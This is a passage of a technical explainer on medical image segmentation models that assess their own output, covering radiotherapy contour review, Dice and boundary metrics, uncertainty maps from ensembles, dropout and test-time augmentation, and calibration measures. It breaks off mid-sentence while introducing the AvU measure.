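# Medical image segmentation models that assess their own output: uncertainty maps, quality scores and critiques for clinicians

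## What segmentation models produce and how clinicians review it

Medical image segmentation assigns a label such as "bladder", "tumour" or "background" to every voxel, or small volume element, of a three-dimensional scan. Hospitals use the result to follow a disease over time, guide surgery and plan radiotherapy. Neural networks can now label a whole scan within seconds, and a clinician usually checks and corrects the result. Some systems also output a self-assessment, which indicates how good the segmentation is or where it may be wrong. This is meant to help a reviewer with little time focus on the areas where the model has probably failed, but the reviewer may then stop checking other areas and miss the errors there.

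Most of the direct evidence comes from radiotherapy, where a professional has to approve each contour before treatment. About half of cancer patients receive radiotherapy at some point, according to *Next-Generation Segmentation in Radiotherapy* (Buchner, Osuala and colleagues, 2026).

### From scan to approved contour

Before radiotherapy for cancer of the larynx, staff acquire a planning CT, a scan of the patient in the treatment position, and send it to contouring software. *Clinical evaluation of three deep learning contouring models for head and neck* (Miovecz, Nagy and colleagues, 2026) tested three commercial tools on the scans of 20 patients with tumours of the larynx or the neighbouring hypopharynx. Two tools ran on servers in the hospital and one ran in the cloud. For each scan, each tool sent the planning system a structure set, which is a file of named outlines such as the brainstem,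 parotid glands and spinal canal.

Some of these outlines are harder to draw than others. Organs at risk are healthy organs that the beams should spare, and their borders mostly show on the scan. The gross tumour volume is the visible tumour, whose edge is often blurred. The clinical target volume adds tissue where cancer may have spread invisibly, so the oncologist has to infer its border from the tumour's biology, the lymphatic drainage and the patient's history. NICE, the public body that assesses health technologies in the UK, reports that in standard practice there, clinical oncologists usually draw the targets, while dosimetrists, technologists or therapeutic radiographers may draw the organs. AI software supplies a first draft in this workflow. In 2024 no commercial system could outline the gross tumour volume, so for this patient the software would outline organs and lymph node regions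 and the oncologist would outline the tumour.

The Royal College of Radiologists' *Guidance on auto-contouring in radiotherapy* (2024) describes how clinicians review a model's contours. The clinician takes one structure at a time, starting with the targets and the organs close to them, because errors there affect the dose most. She scrolls through every slice in the axial, sagittal and coronal planes and compares the outline with the anatomy and the department's contouring protocol. Where they differ, she redraws part of the outline or deletes the structure and starts again, which is sometimes quicker. Under the guidance, she edits only where the change would affect the treatment plan. She then approves the contours, which makes her responsible for their use. Colleagues may check them at a peer review meeting before planners calculate the dose.

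Auto-contours can be hard to review because they tend to have smooth edges and a plausible shape, which hides some errors, and because a reviewer who sees an outline first may shift their own judgement towards it. Software also makes different mistakes from humans. It may skip slices, leave holes in an organ, end the spinal cord contour too early, omit bowel wall next to gas, or fail on a horseshoe kidney or beside a metal hip. Some failures are rare and affect only a few slices of one patient, so a department can easily miss them when it tests a tool on a few dozen cases. The Royal College of Radiologists still regards visual checks by people as the main way to catch them.

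Self-assessment might fill this gap, but a self-assessment computed from the scan alone contains no information about dose. Contour errors matter most where the dose changes steeply over a few millimetres, so the region the self-assessment marks most strongly may not be the one that most needs review.

### Voxel probabilities and masks

Most segmentation models are variants of the U-Net, a network with two halves, an encoder and a decoder. The encoder extracts features from the scan and compresses them, and the decoder enlarges the compressed version step by step until it matches the original grid (Xu, Udupa and colleagues, 2025, *Is the medical image segmentation problem solved?*). Skip connections carry fine detail from each level of the encoder to the corresponding level of the decoder, which helps the network place edges correctly.

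The last layer gives each voxel one raw score, z, for each possible label. A function called softmax then converts the scores into values between 0 and 1 that sum to 1:

p(label k) = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Suppose a voxel near the edge of the parotid gland has a score of 2.0 for "parotid" and 1.5 for "background". Softmax converts these scores to a value of 0.62 for parotid. A voxel in the middle of the gland, with scores of 6.0 and 1.0, gets 0.99. The software then applies a threshold, commonly 0.5, or picks the highest value if there are several labels, so it labels both voxels "parotid". The voxels with that label form the mask, and the mask's outline is the contour. The clinician normally sees only the contour, which doesn't show the difference between 0.62 and 0.99.

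A voxel value of 0.62 means a 62% chance of belonging to the structure only if the model is calibrated, meaning that about 62% of the voxels with that value really do belong to it. Erdur, Rusche and colleagues (2024), in *Deep learning for autosegmentation for radiotherapy treatment planning*, warn against reading the values as probabilities in this way because networks are often too confident.

Self-assessment gives the reviewer some of the missing information in four forms. An uncertainty map shows the model's uncertainty at each voxel, calculated from the predicted probabilities or from the spread between several predictions. A quality score is a single number predicted for the whole segmentation without comparing it to a reference. An explanation, usually a heat map, shows which parts of the image contributed to the output. A critique describes a suspected fault in words, for instance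 that the spinal cord contour ends two slices too early.

### Measuring a contour

To find out whether any of these point at real errors, researchers need a measure of error. The usual one is the Dice coefficient, which compares the model's mask A with a reference mask B:

Dice = 2 |A ∩ B| / (|A| + |B|)

If the reference for a small gland contains 100 voxels and the model marks 80, of which 72 lie inside the reference, Dice is 2 × 72 / (80 + 100) = 0.80. By convention, head and neck researchers treat values above 0.80 as clinically usable and values above 0.90 as comparable to the agreement between two human observers, though Miovecz and colleagues advise caution with both figures.

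The caution is justified because Dice does not depend on where the errors are. In the example, the model missed 28 voxels and added 8. These errors could form a thin rim that any clinician would leave alone, or a lump on the side facing the tumour, and Dice would be 0.80 either way. In a large organ, a lump of that size would barely change Dice.

Other measures compare boundaries. Surface Dice is the share of the two surfaces, taken together, that lies within a chosen tolerance of the other surface, so it ignores deviations too small to matter. The Hausdorff distance is the largest distance from any point on either surface to the nearest point on the other. One stray voxel can greatly increase it, so many studies report the 95th percentile of these distances instead. Added path length is the length of contour that someone has to redraw to reach an acceptable result.

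*Evaluation of measures for assessing time-saving of automatic organ-at-risk segmentation in radiotherapy* (Vaassen, Hazelaar and colleagues, 2019) introduced added path length because the standard measures track contouring time poorly. In its 20 lung cancer patients, according to figures quoted by Buchner and colleagues, correction time had a correlation of 0.87 with added path length, −0.69 with surface Dice, 0.64 with the Hausdorff distance and −0.32 with ordinary Dice. The Dice correlations are negative because better overlap means less work. *Novel Autosegmentation Spatial Similarity Metrics Capture the Time Required to Correct Segmentations*, a larger test on 329 chest CTs, also found the strongest correlation for added path length, at 0.69. Unlike in the first study, ordinary Dice (−0.25) correlated more strongly with correction time than the maximum Hausdorff distance did (0.11).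 The correlation for surface Dice weakened from −0.48 with a tolerance of zero to −0.23 at 4 mm, so the choice of tolerance matters a good deal.

In Vaassen's data, added path length predicted the minutes of editing well but the proportion of time saved poorly (−0.38). None of these measures reliably predicts the effect on dose. Buchner and colleagues cite an analysis of a head and neck segmentation challenge that found no clear relation between geometric accuracy and whether the resulting plan met its dose limits.

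### Experts disagree about the boundary

All of these measures need a reference, which is either one person's drawing or a consensus of several. The Royal College of Radiologists calls manual contours a surrogate for ground truth and suggests judging software against the usual spread between clinicians. That spread can be very wide. Miovecz and colleagues cite a study in which five physicians outlined the neck lymph node regions of the same patient, with volumes ranging from 106 to 430 cm³. Some public datasets record this disagreement. *A Comprehensive Survey of Medical Image Segmentation* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes one of them, LIDC-IDRI, a collection of 1,018 chest CT cases in which four radiologists annotated each scan.

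Some of the disagreement comes from images with no clear edge, some from judgement about where invisible disease might be, and some from different definitions of the same structure. Mirada DLCExpert, one of the three tools that Miovecz and colleagues tested, scored a Dice of 0.40 on the oesophagus and 0.57 on the spinal canal. It uses a narrower anatomical definition of both structures, and its volumes were 35% and 44% of the expert's. On the other five organs it was the most accurate of the three, with a Dice of 0.92. A high-confidence self-assessment of its oesophagus contour would be counted as wrong against this expert's reference, but might be counted as right against a reference that followed the tool's definition.

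Reference contours can also be contaminated by automatic ones. When the same researchers re-analysed their data, they found that in 49 of their 476 comparisons the "expert" contour was effectively identical to an automatic one. They could not determine how this had happened, and they reported a second analysis without the affected contours. Any study that builds its reference by editing automatic contours runs a milder version of this risk, because errors the editor misses remain in the reference.

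Darby, Kilgour and colleagues (2026) reviewed 25 studies in *Inter-observer variability in radiotherapy contouring with the use of autocontouring software* and found that clinicians' contours varied less when they edited a common auto-contour. The reduction was clear for lungs, bladder and heart, but much less so in complex anatomy. The reviewers had some concern about bias in 13 of the studies. In several, clinicians contoured the same scans twice within a few weeks and may have remembered them.

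This kind of agreement is weak evidence of accuracy, because people who start from the same draft will also share its mistakes. In *Real-world clinical impact of implementing and updating a deep learning-based automatic contouring system* (2026), oncologists who drew by hand agreed with one another at a mean Dice of 0.96 for the bladder and 0.64 for the colon. With contours from the updated software, agreement rose to 1.00 and 0.83. A Dice of 1.00 almost certainly means that the oncologists left the software's bladder contour unchanged. They were probably right to, as that contour scored 0.99 against the reference. The software's colon contour scored 0.81, so the case for leaving it unchanged is much weaker.

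### How good auto-contouring is in 2025 and 2026

The drafts are now good for organs with clear borders. In Miovecz and colleagues' head and neck comparison, two tools averaged 0.85 over seven organs, and review took about 5 minutes per patient, compared with 44 minutes for manual contouring. Other reported savings are smaller. *AI-Based Dose Compliance of Secondary Organs at Risk in Head and Neck* (2026) reports that ten organs took 21.2 minutes by hand and 9.25 minutes with checked and adjusted AI contours, while Darby and colleagues cite reductions of 30–40%.

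Tumours and small structures remain difficult to segment. Four models in *Consistency evaluation and performance optimization of deep learning-based auto-contouring for nasopharyngeal carcinoma* (2025) scored above 0.7 on most organs in 30 patients. The two that also outlined the tumour scored below 0.6 on it, and the volume of the pituitary gland could be wrong by a factor of up to four. For rectal cancer, *CT-based auto-segmentation of multiple target volumes for all-in-one radiotherapy in rectal cancer* (2025) reports scores of 0.90 and 0.86 for two clinical target volumes and 0.71 for the visible tumour, in only ten test patients. The tumour's mean Hausdorff distance was close to 80 mm, with a standard deviation of 139 mm, which suggests a few gross failures, with voxels marked far from the tumour, among otherwise reasonable results.

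Newer models that take text instructions have not solved the problem. Buchner and colleagues report that one such model, VoxTell, scored 0.61 on 93 lung cancer cases without extra training, while a conventional network tuned to the task scored 0.69, a difference that was not statistically significant.

ARCHERY, the largest recent trial, recruited more than 1,000 patients in India, South Africa, Jordan and Malaysia to test software that draws the contours and also arranges the beams. *AI tool for radiotherapy shows promise in global effort to eliminate cervical cancer* (King's College London, 2026) reports, ahead of journal publication, that plans were of a high standard in over 95% of cervical and 85% of prostate cases. These figures are encouraging, but they cover whole plans and do not measure the quality of the contours separately.

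### Accuracy, time and reliance

A model's self-assessment can change the accuracy of the contour the clinician approves after editing, the time she spends, and her reliance on the model, meaning how readily she keeps its output. The time measured should include reading the uncertainty map or critique. Reliance is appropriate when she keeps correct output and overrules errors. A study that measures only one of these three effects can mislead.

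The three can vary separately. In the rectal cancer study, two oncologists corrected automatic contours for the same ten patients. One spent an average of 164 seconds per patient, the other 671. These times alone don't show whether the faster oncologist was more skilled with the editing tools, was less troubled by small deviations, or accepted errors that the other removed.

To measure how much clinicians rely on a draft segmentation, researchers need drafts they know are wrong. The Royal College of Radiologists mentions deliberately introducing errors as one way to get them. Its suggestions for countering automation bias, the habit of accepting an automated result with too little scrutiny, also include displaying output uncertainties. Whether the display reduces this bias depends partly on what reviewers do with the regions it leaves unmarked.

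## Computing a map of where the model is unsure

The cheapest way to make an uncertainty map uses the probability that the network has already computed for each voxel. With two possible labels, the entropy of a probability p is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Entropy is 0 bits when p is 0 or 1 and peaks at 1 bit when p is 0.5. The voxel at the edge of the parotid gland, where p is 0.62, has an entropy of 0.96 bits, while the voxel in the middle of the gland, where p is 0.99, has 0.08 bits. A map coloured by entropy therefore tends to show a bright band along the contour.

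This map needs no extra runs of the network. Developers also use other scores, such as the gap between the two highest probabilities or the distance of p from 0.5. Maganti and Gowda (2026) point out in *A Decision-Aware Evaluation Protocol for Uncertainty in Medical Image Segmentation* that the choice hardly matters with two labels. All of these scores put the pixels in the same order, so a reviewer who starts with the most doubtful region would start in the same place with any of them.

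The map misses errors that the network makes with high confidence. If the network gives a probability of 0.99 to the wrong label for a voxel, the map shows little uncertainty there. Shet, Liang and Zhang (2026), in *Reliability analysis for BraTS-GoAT segmentation*, show this happening on poor images. They trained nnU-Net, a U-Net that configures itself to each dataset, on brain tumour MRI and artificially degraded 271 test scans. Under a severe bias field, which is a gradual drift in brightness across the image, average Dice fell from 0.900 to 0.882 and the gap between the network's confidence and its accuracy grew by about 25%, but its average uncertainty rose by only about 5%.

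### Ambiguity in the image and ignorance in the model

An image may not contain enough information to determine the correct label. *Pareto-Guided Optimization for Uncertainty-Aware Medical Image Segmentation* (2026) names imprecise annotation and partial volume effects, where one voxel contains two tissues, as causes of uncertainty at boundaries. The right label can also depend on its purpose. In an example from *SPA*, a paper on adapting segmentations to what the user needs, a clinician might label a boundary pixel as tumour in diagnosis, to avoid underestimating the disease, but as normal tissue in radiotherapy, to protect sensitive structures. These kinds of uncertainty are called aleatoric, and training on more scans of the same kind does not remove them.

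In other cases, such as a horseshoe kidney, the image is clear to a clinician but unlike the scans the network was trained on. This causes epistemic uncertainty, which training on more scans of similar cases can reduce.

The difference could matter to a reviewer, who can probably see the right answer and correct the contour if the model lacked relevant training data. If the image is ambiguous, looking longer may not help, and a colleague might reasonably draw a different border. A single value of 0.62 can come from either cause, so most methods try to separate the two by making several predictions for the same voxel and measuring how much they differ.

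### Three measures from several predictions

Suppose a system has K predictions for one voxel, p₁ to p_K, with mean p̄. Three measures are common:

Standard deviation: s = √[ Σᵢ (pᵢ − p̄)² / (K − 1) ]

Predictive entropy: H(p̄)

Mutual information: MI = H(p̄) − (1/K) Σᵢ H(pᵢ)

The standard deviation measures how far apart the predictions are. Predictive entropy measures the total uncertainty in their average. The last term in the third formula is the average entropy of the individual predictions, which researchers usually attribute to ambiguity in the image. Subtracting it from the total leaves the mutual information, the part of the uncertainty that comes from disagreement between predictions. Researchers usually attribute this part to gaps in what the model has learned. According to *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a review of the field, Depeweg and colleagues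 formalised this split in 2018.

If five of ten networks give a voxel a probability of 0.9 and the other five give it 0.3, the mean is 0.6. Every prediction lies 0.3 from the mean, so the squared differences add up to 0.9. Dividing by 9 and taking the square root gives a standard deviation of 0.32. The entropy of the mean is 0.971 bits. The individual entropies are 0.469 bits for 0.9 and 0.881 bits for 0.3, which average 0.675 bits. The mutual information is the entropy of the mean minus this average, about 0.30 bits.

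If all ten networks instead give 0.6, the entropy of the mean is still 0.971 bits, but the standard deviation and the mutual information are both zero. On a standard-deviation map, this voxel looks the same as one in the middle of the gland where all ten networks give 0.99, even though 0.6 is close to even odds.

| Ten predictions | Mean | Standard deviation | Entropy of the mean (bits) | Average entropy (bits) | Mutual information (bits) |
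|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five at 0.9, five at 0.3 | 0.60 | 0.316 | 0.971 | 0.675 | 0.296 |
| All at 0.6 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.971 | 0.971 | 0 |
| All at 0.99 | 0.99 | 0 | 0.081 | 0.081 | 0 |

An entropy map misses a different distinction, because it gives the first two voxels the same colour although the networks disagree about one and agree about the other. A reviewer therefore needs to know which measure the map shows, and a legend that reads only "uncertainty" omits this. The values are also hard to compare between tools. Some researchers divide by K instead of K − 1, which would change 0.32 to 0.30, and some use natural logarithms, which lower the maximum entropy from 1 to 0.69.

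The split can also be made with variance. The total, p̄(1 − p̄), equals the average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) plus the variance between the predictions (dividing by K). For the voxel with divided predictions, that is 0.24 = 0.15 + 0.09. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) prefers this version because mutual information does not always rise when predictions spread further around the same mean. Maganti (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation*, prefers mutual information, arguing that variance is high near 0.5 even when the predictions agree. That is true of the total, but the variance between predictions is zero whenever they agree.

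### Several predictions from one network

Dropout switches off a random part of a network at each training step, which discourages the network from relying heavily on any one part. It normally stops after training, but Monte Carlo dropout, which Gal and Ghahramani proposed in 2016, leaves it on and runs the network on the same scan many times. Each run uses a slightly different sub-network, and the spread of the results indicates how much the prediction depends on particular parts of the network. Under certain assumptions, the runs approximate draws from the range of networks that would fit the training data.

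*Fully automated segmentation of clinical target volume in cervical cancer* (Zabihollahy, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2022) applied the method to radiotherapy. The system processed each MRI scan 100 times and mapped the uncertainty of the target contour, so that the physician could look most carefully at the doubtful parts. Fewer runs may be enough, since Maganti saw diminishing returns beyond about 20 to 30.

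The sub-networks share most of their weights, so they can all make the same mistake. Wong, Sarikaya and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence is Not Reliability*, ran two brain tumour networks 20 times per patient on 126 patients. On the enhancing tumour, the part that takes up contrast agent, one network had a mean Dice of 0.918 and an average entropy of 0.336. The other was less accurate but appeared more certain, with a mean Dice of 0.714 and an average entropy of 0.054. Its entropy stayed near zero even in patients where its Dice was below 0.6.

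Test-time augmentation changes the scan and keeps the network fixed. The software flips or rotates the image, segments each version, returns the results to the original orientation and compares them voxel by voxel. Rotating a scan doesn't change which structures are blood vessels, so a change in the prediction is a sign of instability. The method needs no extra training, and a few runs are enough. Maganti's version used six orientations and was 3.1 times faster than dropout with 30 runs.

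The map can only show instability under the transformations the developer chose, and those transformations must not themselves worsen the predictions. In *SegWithU* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), averaging predictions over eight combinations of flips lowered Dice on heart MRI from 0.90 to 0.66, but lowered it by less than 0.02 on brain MRI and abdominal CT. A mirrored heart has its chambers on the wrong sides, which may explain the larger drop. In such a case, the map partly shows the effect of the flips themselves.

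Researchers have also disagreed about what test-time augmentation measures. Two influential papers, from 2018 and 2019, presented it as a measure of ambiguity in the image. In *ValUES*, Kahl, Lüth and colleagues (2024) tested this on scans labelled by several annotators and on images that differed from the training data. The mutual information from augmented images behaved much like that from an ensemble of separate networks, so they concluded that the method is better suited to measuring uncertainty in the model itself.

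### Training several networks or sampling the weights

A deep ensemble consists of several networks with the same design but different random starting weights, so each trains differently. The networks should agree where the training data determine the answer, and they can differ more elsewhere.

The main drawback is training time. Each network in Shet and colleagues' study took about 29 hours to train on a data-centre GPU, so they used only three. On the degraded brain scans, disagreement between the three rose by about 23% under the severe bias field and 31% under severe blur, while the single network's confidence barely changed. Disagreement was therefore a much better warning of an unusual scan, but it became less precise at locating individual errors as the images got worse. On undegraded scans, the ensemble improved Dice by only 0.003 to 0.007.

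An ensemble can also miss errors that all its networks learned. The networks usually train on the same reference contours, so if those contours consistently end the oesophagus at the wrong level, the networks will probably all end it there too.

Bayesian neural networks replace each fixed weight with a probability distribution. The software draws a new set of weights for every run, and the differences between runs show how much the prediction depends on weights that the training data did not determine. Maganti says the full approach takes too much computation for modern networks, so researchers approximate it. One approximation, SWAG, saves the weights repeatedly towards the end of ordinary training, fits a Gaussian distribution to them and samples new weights from it. SWAG needs one training run but more storage, and each sample still requires its own pass over the scan.

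SWAG misses solutions that a different training run might have found. Christensen, Dahl and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Rethinking Uncertainty Quantification and Entanglement in Image Segmentation* that drawing all samples from a single training run limits their diversity in both SWAG and dropout. *A Deeper Look into Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2022) compared ensembles with several other methods, including Flipout, another way of sampling weights. Ensembles gave the best uncertainty estimates in both classification and regression.

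### Models that draw several plausible masks

A per-voxel uncertainty map does not show which uncertain voxels belong together. Suppose two radiologists outline a lung nodule and two others see no nodule. A well-calibrated network would give every voxel in the disputed area a nodule probability of about 0.5. The resulting map would not show that the choice is between a whole nodule and none. Labelling each voxel independently at random with that probability would produce a speckled shape that no radiologist drew. Multiple-hypothesis models instead produce complete alternative masks.

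The Probabilistic U-Net, which Kohl and colleagues introduced in 2018, adds two encoders to a U-Net. During training, one encoder receives the scan and an expert's mask and compresses them into a short code, which the U-Net uses to reproduce that mask. The other encoder receives only the scan and learns to predict the range of codes that the first would produce. The training loss penalizes any mismatch between the two encoders' outputs, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. A new scan has no expert mask, so the software draws codes from the second encoder's range, and the U-Net uses each code to produce one complete mask. A voxel's uncertainty is how much it varies across these masks.

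PHiSeg (Baumgartner et al., 2019) uses codes at several resolutions, so the overall shape and the fine detail of the edge can vary separately. Stochastic segmentation networks predict an average score for each voxel and how the scores vary together, then draw masks from that joint distribution. Diffusion models start from random noise and remove it step by step, so different noise can produce a different mask.

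Models differ in how much computation they need to produce each mask. The Probabilistic U-Net can reuse most of its computation and repeat only the last layers for each new mask, whereas Christensen and colleagues' diffusion model needed ten denoising steps per mask. Training data is often a bigger obstacle than computation, because a model ideally needs several annotations of each scan to learn how experts differ, and few datasets have them.

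These models can also miss unfamiliar cases. They learn the range of answers in their training data, and an unusual scan may produce ten almost identical masks because every mask comes from the same weights. In Kahl and colleagues' tests, stochastic segmentation networks best reproduced annotators' disagreement but did poorly at detecting failed segmentations. Christensen and colleagues generally got better results by combining a multiple-mask model with an ensemble than by using the model alone.

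When the samples come from different codes and the weights stay fixed, Kahl and colleagues interpret mutual information, the disagreement between samples, as ambiguity in the image, which reverses the usual interpretation. Christensen and colleagues argue against applying the split to such models because they know of no formal theory that justifies it.

### Does the split hold on real scans?

Kahl and colleagues could separate ambiguity from ignorance on artificial images of spheres and cubes, where they controlled both. On real lung scans, the measures meant for ambiguity were not clearly better than mutual information at matching where radiologists disagreed. *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024) found that neither of two common methods could separate ambiguity from ignorance. In *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*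 (2022), Wimmer, Sale and colleagues question whether average entropy and mutual information are appropriate measures of the two.

More recent networks have not solved the problem. Across the methods that Christensen and colleagues tested with weight sampling or an ensemble, the uncertainty assigned to the model averaged less than a fifth of that assigned to the image. The total was therefore almost the same as the image uncertainty alone.

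The split can attribute doubt to the wrong cause. Suppose experts are evenly divided over a voxel, so the correct probability is 0.5. If five overconfident networks give it 0.99 and five give it 0.01, the mean is 0.5 and the total entropy is 1 bit. The mutual information is 0.92 bits, so the formula attributes almost all of the doubt to the model, although the image is ambiguous. The opposite mistake can occur if ten networks trained without images of metal implants all give 0.5 to a voxel beside one. The formula would then attribute all of the doubt to the image. The split alone is therefore not enough evidence for a display to tell clinicians which cause applies.

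### Estimating uncertainty in a single pass

Some recent methods try to avoid repeated runs. SegWithU adds a small module to a finished segmentation network and leaves the network's weights and masks unchanged. The network processes the scan once. The module then takes features from three places near the end of the decoder and reduces them to eight values per voxel, which it combines with eight fixed patterns of plus and minus signs. Each pattern k produces a small change, Δz⁽ᵏ⁾, to the voxel's raw scores z. The module converts the altered scores back to probabilities and measures how much they vary:

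p⁽ᵏ⁾ = softmax(z + Δz⁽ᵏ⁾)

U = Σ_c Var_k(p_c⁽ᵏ⁾)

Here c runs over the possible labels. A large U means that small changes to the scores, in directions the module has learned, would noticeably change the prediction. The module then combines U with other signals, including the entropy of the original output, to make two maps. One adjusts the probabilities to improve calibration, and the other ranks voxels by how likely they are to be wrong.

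Unlike dropout or an ensemble, SegWithU learns directly from the network's mistakes. It needs training scans with reference segmentations, and part of the training loss penalises it when it ranks a wrong voxel as less uncertain than a correct one. SegWithU therefore measures how closely a voxel resembles places where this network has failed before, so it may miss a new kind of failure. Fu and colleagues did not test it on scans from scanners or hospitals held out of the training data.

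*LEXU* (Abutalip et al., 2026) instead uses the regions where several experts disagreed as its training signal. It reports a 23% improvement in pixel-level correlation with expert disagreement, also from a single pass. Such a map mainly shows ambiguity in the image, and it needs the same scarce multi-expert data as the Probabilistic U-Net.

### How the methods rank in 2026

Researchers often compare uncertainty maps by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong voxel has a higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen correct one. Guessing scores 0.5. High scores are common in three-dimensional scans, where most voxels are obvious background. Fu and colleagues report these results:

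| Method | AUROC, heart MRI | AUROC, brain MRI | AUROC, abdominal CT | Seconds per abdominal CT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SegWithU | 0.984 | 0.995 | 0.993 | 14.5 |
| Ensemble of five | 0.981 | 0.992 | 0.992 | 39.5 |
| Test-time augmentation, eight flips | 0.983 | 0.992 | 0.990 | 31.3 |
| Entropy of one output, after rescaling the scores | 0.971 | 0.985 | 0.986 | not reported |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.955 | 0.967 | 0.952 | 90.4 |

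SegWithU's lead over the ensemble is small, and the CT results come from only ten test cases. The ensemble was also at a disadvantage because each member trained on only part of the data. More strikingly, dropout did worse than the entropy of a single output on all three datasets, even though it took the longest on the CT scans.

Dropout's results depend heavily on how researchers set it up. In Maganti's study of blood vessels in retinal photographs, dropout scored 0.722 and test-time augmentation 0.881, but he had applied dropout in only one place, just before the final layer. Maganti and Gowda later found that this placement makes dropout look considerably worse than it is. They spread it through several layers and gave both methods the same number of runs, on photographs of retinas, skin lesions and bowel polyps. Test-time augmentation still scored higher in all 24 of their main comparisons,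 by an average of 0.035. When dropout had 50 runs and test-time augmentation had six, dropout matched it on one retinal dataset and beat it on the other.

The same study found that no method was best overall. Ensembles beat test-time augmentation on two of the four datasets, lost on one with only 16 training images, and showed no clear difference on the fourth. The uncertainty score from a single output also performed well. Test-time augmentation beat it in seven of nine combinations of dataset and network, but by a small average margin, and lost in the other two.

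Christensen and colleagues compared 19 combinations of methods on three datasets, testing calibration, recognition of unfamiliar images and how well uncertainty matched annotators' disagreement. On nasopharyngeal tumours, which four radiologists had outlined for radiotherapy, an ensemble of ordinary networks came first with an average rank of 1.6, ahead of dropout on an ordinary network (4.3), SWAG (5.3) and the Probabilistic U-Net alone (18.3). The ordinary ensemble also came first on the eye images, and second to an ensemble of diffusion models on lung nodules. The images were small, two-dimensional and mostly cropped around the structure of interest, and the comparison did not include test-time augmentation or SegWithU.

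Ensembles therefore have the strongest record across different tasks, but a hospital that buys a finished contouring tool cannot easily add one. Dropout and SegWithU need access to the network's internals. Test-time augmentation only requires running the tool several times on altered scans, so it is the most practical of these methods to add to a finished tool, provided the alterations do not themselves cause errors.

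## Checking whether uncertain regions are wrong regions

Fu and colleagues report AUROC values mostly above 0.95, but a reviewer who follows an uncertainty map with such a score could still miss serious errors, because the score depends largely on obvious background that she would not search anyway. She needs to know what fraction of the marked voxels are wrong and what fraction of the wrong voxels are marked. Many studies instead report calibration, which measures how closely a model's confidence matches its accuracy.

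### Calibration error

A network's confidence in a voxel is the probability it gives to the label it chose. To measure how far this confidence is from the share of labels that are right, researchers sort the voxels into bins by confidence and calculate the expected calibration error, or ECE:

ECE = Σ_m (n_m / n) × |acc_m − conf_m|

Here n_m is the number of voxels in bin m, n is the total number, acc_m is the share of the bin's voxels with the right label, and conf_m is their average confidence.

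Suppose 1,000 voxels lie close to a contour. The network labels 600 of them with 90% confidence and gets 80% of those right. It labels the other 400 with 60% confidence and gets 60% right. The expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.06. If the researchers then include 99,000 background voxels on which the network is well calibrated, ECE drops to 0.0006, although nothing near the contour has changed.

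For this reason, many researchers measure ECE only near the structure. *Budget-Aware Uncertainty for Radiotherapy Segmentation QA Using nnU-Net* (Brioso, Mondo and colleagues, 2026) counts voxels within 15 mm of the predicted or the reference contour. *CARD* (2026) uses the reference mask enlarged by 10 pixels. *Evaluation of Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Software Ensembles for Hippocampal Segmentation* (Oliveira-Stahl, Schroder and colleagues, 2026) also reports a version with equal numbers of voxels in every bin, calculated separately for the hippocampus and the background. The choice can change the result a great deal. The best-calibrated model in *Specificity- and Calibration-Aware Breast Ultrasound Segmentation via Entropy-Guided Boundary Supervision* (2026) had an ECE of 0.0095 over the whole image but 0.081 over the foreground. Wong and colleagues point out that a single figure for a tumour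 can likewise hide a badly calibrated part of it.

An ECE of zero does not guarantee that the uncertainty map shows where the errors are. Suppose the network gives 100,000 voxels a 99% chance of being background, and 99,000 of them are background. The network is calibrated on these voxels, but the other 1,000 could all belong to one missed lesion. Their entropy is only 0.08 bits, so the map is dark there. The map is bright along a correctly placed contour, where many voxels have probabilities close to 0.5. If the network is calibrated and labels those voxels with 60% confidence, about 60% of the voxels the reviewer inspects there need no correction.

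### Temperature scaling

The simplest remedy for an overconfident network is temperature scaling, which divides every raw score by one number, T, before the softmax:

p(label k) = exp(z_k / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Developers usually fit T on held-out scans with reference contours. A T above 1 lowers the confidence everywhere. With T = 3, confidence at the voxel on the edge of the parotid gland, with scores of 2.0 and 1.5, falls from 0.62 to 0.54. Confidence at the voxel in the middle, with scores of 6.0 and 1.0, falls from 0.993 to 0.84. Each voxel's highest-scoring label stays the same, so the mask doesn't change.

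Brioso and colleagues tested temperature scaling on a network that outlined the lymph nodes and spleen in 45 patients due to have their bone marrow and lymph nodes irradiated before a transplant. With T = 3, ECE near the contour halved from 0.062 to 0.031, and Dice stayed at 0.838. When they averaged predictions over several saved copies of the network and several altered versions of each scan, the probabilities were already softer, and the same T raised ECE from 0.041 to 0.048. A developer who changes the system therefore needs to choose T again.

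A single temperature also cannot correct a network that is overconfident in some regions and underconfident in others. In the breast ultrasound study, a single T slightly increased ECE, while a T that varied across the image reduced it by 53%. Mody, Chaves-de-Plaza and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Uncertainty-Error Correspondence in Deep Bayesian Medical Image Segmentation*, doubt that either kind of temperature would remain effective on unfamiliar scans, because both depend on the data used to fit them.

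For a single network with two labels, temperature scaling can make the probabilities better calibrated, but it doesn't change how the voxels rank by uncertainty. A reviewer who starts with the most uncertain region will therefore start in the same place as before.

### Precision and recall of flagged voxels

To test a map as a guide to errors, researchers pick a threshold, flag every voxel whose uncertainty exceeds it, and compare the flags with the voxels that are actually wrong. Suppose a region of 10,000 voxels gives these counts:

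| | Uncertain (flagged) | Certain (not flagged) |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate label | 500 | 9,000 |
| Inaccurate label | 300 | 200 |

If an uncertainty map flags 800 voxels, and 300 of them are among the segmentation's 500 wrong voxels, then its precision, the share of flagged voxels that are wrong, is 300 / 800 = 37.5%. Its recall, the share of wrong voxels that it flags, is 300 / 500 = 60%. A reviewer who checked only the flagged voxels would spend most of her time on correct ones and miss 200 errors. Lowering the uncertainty threshold usually raises recall and lowers precision, so researchers often plot one against the other and report the area under the curve.

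The accuracy-versus-uncertainty measure, AvU, combines the four counts into one number. It adds the accurate-certain and inaccurate-uncertain voxels and divides by all voxels:

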